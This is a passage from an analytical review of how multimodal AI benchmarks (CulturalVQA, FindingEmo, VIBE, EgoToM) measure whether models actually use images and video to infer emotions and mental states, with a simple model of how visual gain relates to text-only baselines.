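In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025), a more structured prompt raised the scores of two newer models on these questions, by 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The prompt leads the model to consider what it perceives, then the situation, then the relevant social norms. Testing the same prompt without the frames would show whether the models used the images better or only reasoned better about the text.

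### Answer options that give the answer away

Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark has 5,095 questions about 394 photographs from many cultures. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and options, and two annotators with a background in cultural studies reviewed them, but there was no automatic filter for questions that a model could answer without the picture. The table shows the percentage of questions that three generations of Qwen models answered correctly on photographs from two of the three source collections. CulturalVQA covers traditions, food and clothing in 11 countries, and FindingEmo consists of social scenes from the web.

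| Model | CulturalVQA, no image | CulturalVQA, with image | FindingEmo, no image | FindingEmo, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 39.8 | 60.9 | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 93.5 | 93.6 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.6 | 95.7 | 90.5 | 92.9 |

The newer models hardly need the photographs to answer the questions. One question is what a group of children are most likely feeling, based on their expressions and gestures. The options are disappointed in the activity, nervous about being outside, confused about their surroundings, and happy together. All three models chose "happy together" without seeing the children. Another question is whether a boy sitting in a basin is worried, comfortable, bored or upset. All three chose "comfortable". People judged both questions unanswerable without the picture.

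Both questions offer one pleasant option and three unpleasant ones. The pleasant option is often right in this benchmark because the annotators removed content that showed people as undignified, and the remaining correct answers tend to describe harmony and competence. A program that always chose the most positive option would probably do well.

Al Nazi and colleagues blame training for helpfulness and safety, which they think makes models prefer socially desirable answers. That may contribute, but a model could make the same choices just because children in photographs are usually happy. The people could say that they didn't know, whereas the models had to choose an option, and people who had to guess might well pick the pleasant one too. The two published examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how much of the 95 per cent it explains.

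The newer models already score high from the text alone, so their small gains from images don't prove that they ignore the pictures. On FindingEmo, adding the photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by only 2.5 points, but that removed about a quarter of its errors. Qwen-VL-Chat gains much more from the images but is clearly the worst of the three at answering the questions, so a gain is only informative alongside the text-only score.

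### Seeing a cue and reading it

A model can get a question wrong because it misses the relevant cue or because it misinterprets it. *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) aims to separate these errors. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes and a slumped posture, while his partner, who is in a hospital gown, pats his leg. InternVL2-26B detected the smile but interpreted it as joy.

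The team took clips of less than four seconds from Chinese and English-language shows, choosing ones in which models had misidentified the speaker's emotion. Annotators then checked more than 1,200 cues that InternVL2-26B had mentioned in its descriptions of the speakers' faces and bodies. They found that 27.3 per cent of the cues were not in the clip. Of the cues that were there, the model had misinterpreted 27.5 per cent. About 53 per cent of all the cues were both real and correctly interpreted. These error rates are probably too high for video in general, since the team chose clips on which models had failed. They also exclude cues that the model failed to mention.

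The VIBE benchmark tests interpretation by itself. Each question names a cue that appears in the clip and offers two interpretations of it. The best model, GPT-4o mini, answered 75.3 per cent of the 994 questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two people who each answered 100 questions averaged 92.5 per cent.

GPT-4o mini's average combines very different scores. It scored over 90 per cent when InternVL2's original interpretation of the cue was right and the team had written a wrong alternative. When the original was wrong and the team had written the correct alternative, it scored 31 per cent if that alternative named another emotion and 17 per cent if it only negated the original. People scored 89 and 82 per cent on the same kinds of question.

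The published averages imply that the original interpretation was right in about three-quarters of the questions, so a program that always chose it would score about 75 per cent, as GPT-4o mini did. The model may have relied on what a smile or a frown usually means and made little use of the rest of the clip. Testing it on the same questions without the clips would show whether its answers depended on them.

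Errors of seeing and errors of interpretation combine in a simple way. Suppose a model sees the relevant cue 70 per cent of the time and interprets it correctly 90 per cent of those times. When it doesn't see the cue, it guesses among four options. Its score is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.63 + 0.075 = 70.5 per cent

Two models could both score 70.5 per cent when the cue appears in a picture, but for different reasons. One might score 90 per cent when the question states the cue in words, which suggests that it often misses the cue in the picture. The other might see the cue 90 per cent of the time but interpret it correctly only about 76 per cent of those times, so stating the cue in words would raise its score only to 76 per cent. Giving a model both versions of the question therefore shows whether its main problem is seeing the cue or interpreting it.

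More generally, let s be the share of times that the model sees the cue, r the share of those times that it interprets the cue correctly, and b the text-only baseline. Then

score = s × r + (1 − s) × b

visual gain = s × (r − b)

In the first example, the visual gain is 0.70 × (0.90 − 0.25), or 45.5 points. If badly written options raise the baseline to 40 per cent, the score rises to 75 per cent and the visual gain falls to 35 points, although the model detects and interprets the cue as well as before. With a baseline of 95 per cent, even a model that never missed or misread a cue could gain only 5 points.

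This formula assumes that a model given the cue relies on it entirely. Real models may combine the cue with the text, and may do so badly. Chakraborty and colleagues asked InternVL2-26B to name speakers' emotions in over 9,000 clips. Its F1 score was 0.493 with the transcript alone, 0.457 with the video alone and 0.468 with both. The visual gain is therefore negative, even though the video alone gave the model a good deal of information.

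In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini judged the emotions from the transcripts alone, from InternVL2's written descriptions of the clips alone, and from both together. The team then combined these answers by a weighted vote, which scored 0.592 on the Chinese clips, compared with 0.568 from the transcripts alone. The descriptions must therefore have contained useful information that the transcripts lacked. A low visual gain can therefore mean that a model combines evidence poorly, as models also do when modalities conflict.

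### Video without dialogue

Dialogue often reveals what people think, so a stricter test leaves it out. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on EgoToM, a benchmark of everyday videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. A model receives frames from the video, a question and several possible answers, but no dialogue or description. It has to identify the wearer's goal, what the wearer believes at the end of the clip or what the wearer will do next. In one clip, the wearer is painting playground equipment, and the correct answer about the goal is to finish painting it.

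The videos show what the wearer is doing and looking towards, but usually not the wearer's face. Like the animated triangles, EgoToM therefore tests whether a model can infer mental states from actions and surroundings, and it offers little evidence about whether models can read expressions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Goal | Belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, last 30 seconds of video | 88 | 72 | 78 |
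| Gemini 2.5 Flash, video | 86 | 47 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, video | 87 | 44 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, video | 69 | 20 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, video | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, written narration | 85 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, question and options only | 15 | 18 | 6 |

Several models infer goals as well as people but are far worse at inferring beliefs and next actions. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, still scored well below people, with 51 per cent on beliefs and 56 per cent on next actions.

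Adding video raises GPT-4 Turbo's scores by 68, 27 and 36 points, far more than any gain on MoMentS. The video was clearly essential, but the low baseline exaggerates the gains. Without video, the model scored only 6 per cent on next actions, so it must have favoured the wrong options over the right one. Some of the gain comes from correcting that bias towards wrong answers.

The written narration helps to separate seeing from interpreting. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well with the narration as with the video. (Liu and colleagues read these scores off published charts, so differences of a point or two mean little.) If the model's main problem had been seeing what the wearer did, the narration should have helped a lot, but the model still scored 25 points below people on beliefs and 34 points below on next actions. Interpretation therefore seems to be the greater difficulty, unless the narrations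 omit details that the answers depend on. Some answers are also debatable. People agreed with the belief answers only 72 per cent of the time. For a clip of someone assembling a computer, the answer marked correct is that the wearer believes the processor assembly needs additional components.

Liu and colleagues also improved the models' scores by adjusting their internal activity. They calculated a visual correction by comparing normal frames with frames altered to mislead the model, and a reasoning correction by comparing right answers with wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the belief score rose by 2 points with the visual correction alone, 7 with the reasoning correction alone, and 16 with both. These gains also suggest that the model's difficulty was not mainly visual, although the large combined effect means both corrections mattered.

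The team calculated the corrections from 30 per cent of EgoToM's questions and their answers, then tested them on the rest. The reasoning correction could therefore have partly taught the model what a correct EgoToM answer tends to look like. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because corrections from EgoToM raised a smaller Qwen model's score on another test, *MMToM-QA*. With only the videos as evidence, its score on the belief questions rose from 47 to 64 per cent, where guessing gets 50.

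### From a score to a claim about the model

A high score on a text-only test is good evidence that a model can infer what someone would usually believe or feel in the circumstances described. That ability helps a user who describes an incident at work and asks how a colleague probably feels. The score doesn't justify relying on the model to judge the colleague's feelings from a photograph, because the test contained no images.

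A high score on a picture test is evidence that a model uses the pictures only if the model scores much lower from the text alone. LLaVA-Video-7B's 52 per cent on MoMentS, 6 points above its score from the transcript, is therefore stronger evidence of this than Qwen2.5-VL's 95.7 per cent on the CulturalVQA photographs. Such evidence usually still concerns what observers perceive, not what the person felt.

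Visual gain also covers everything in the picture, including the room, the clothes and the other people. To show that a model reads faces, a tester would have to withhold only the faces. The MoMentS questions that annotators tagged as depending on facial expression or gaze would suit such a test. Blurring the faces would show how much of the 6.5-point gain comes from them and how much from the rest of the video.
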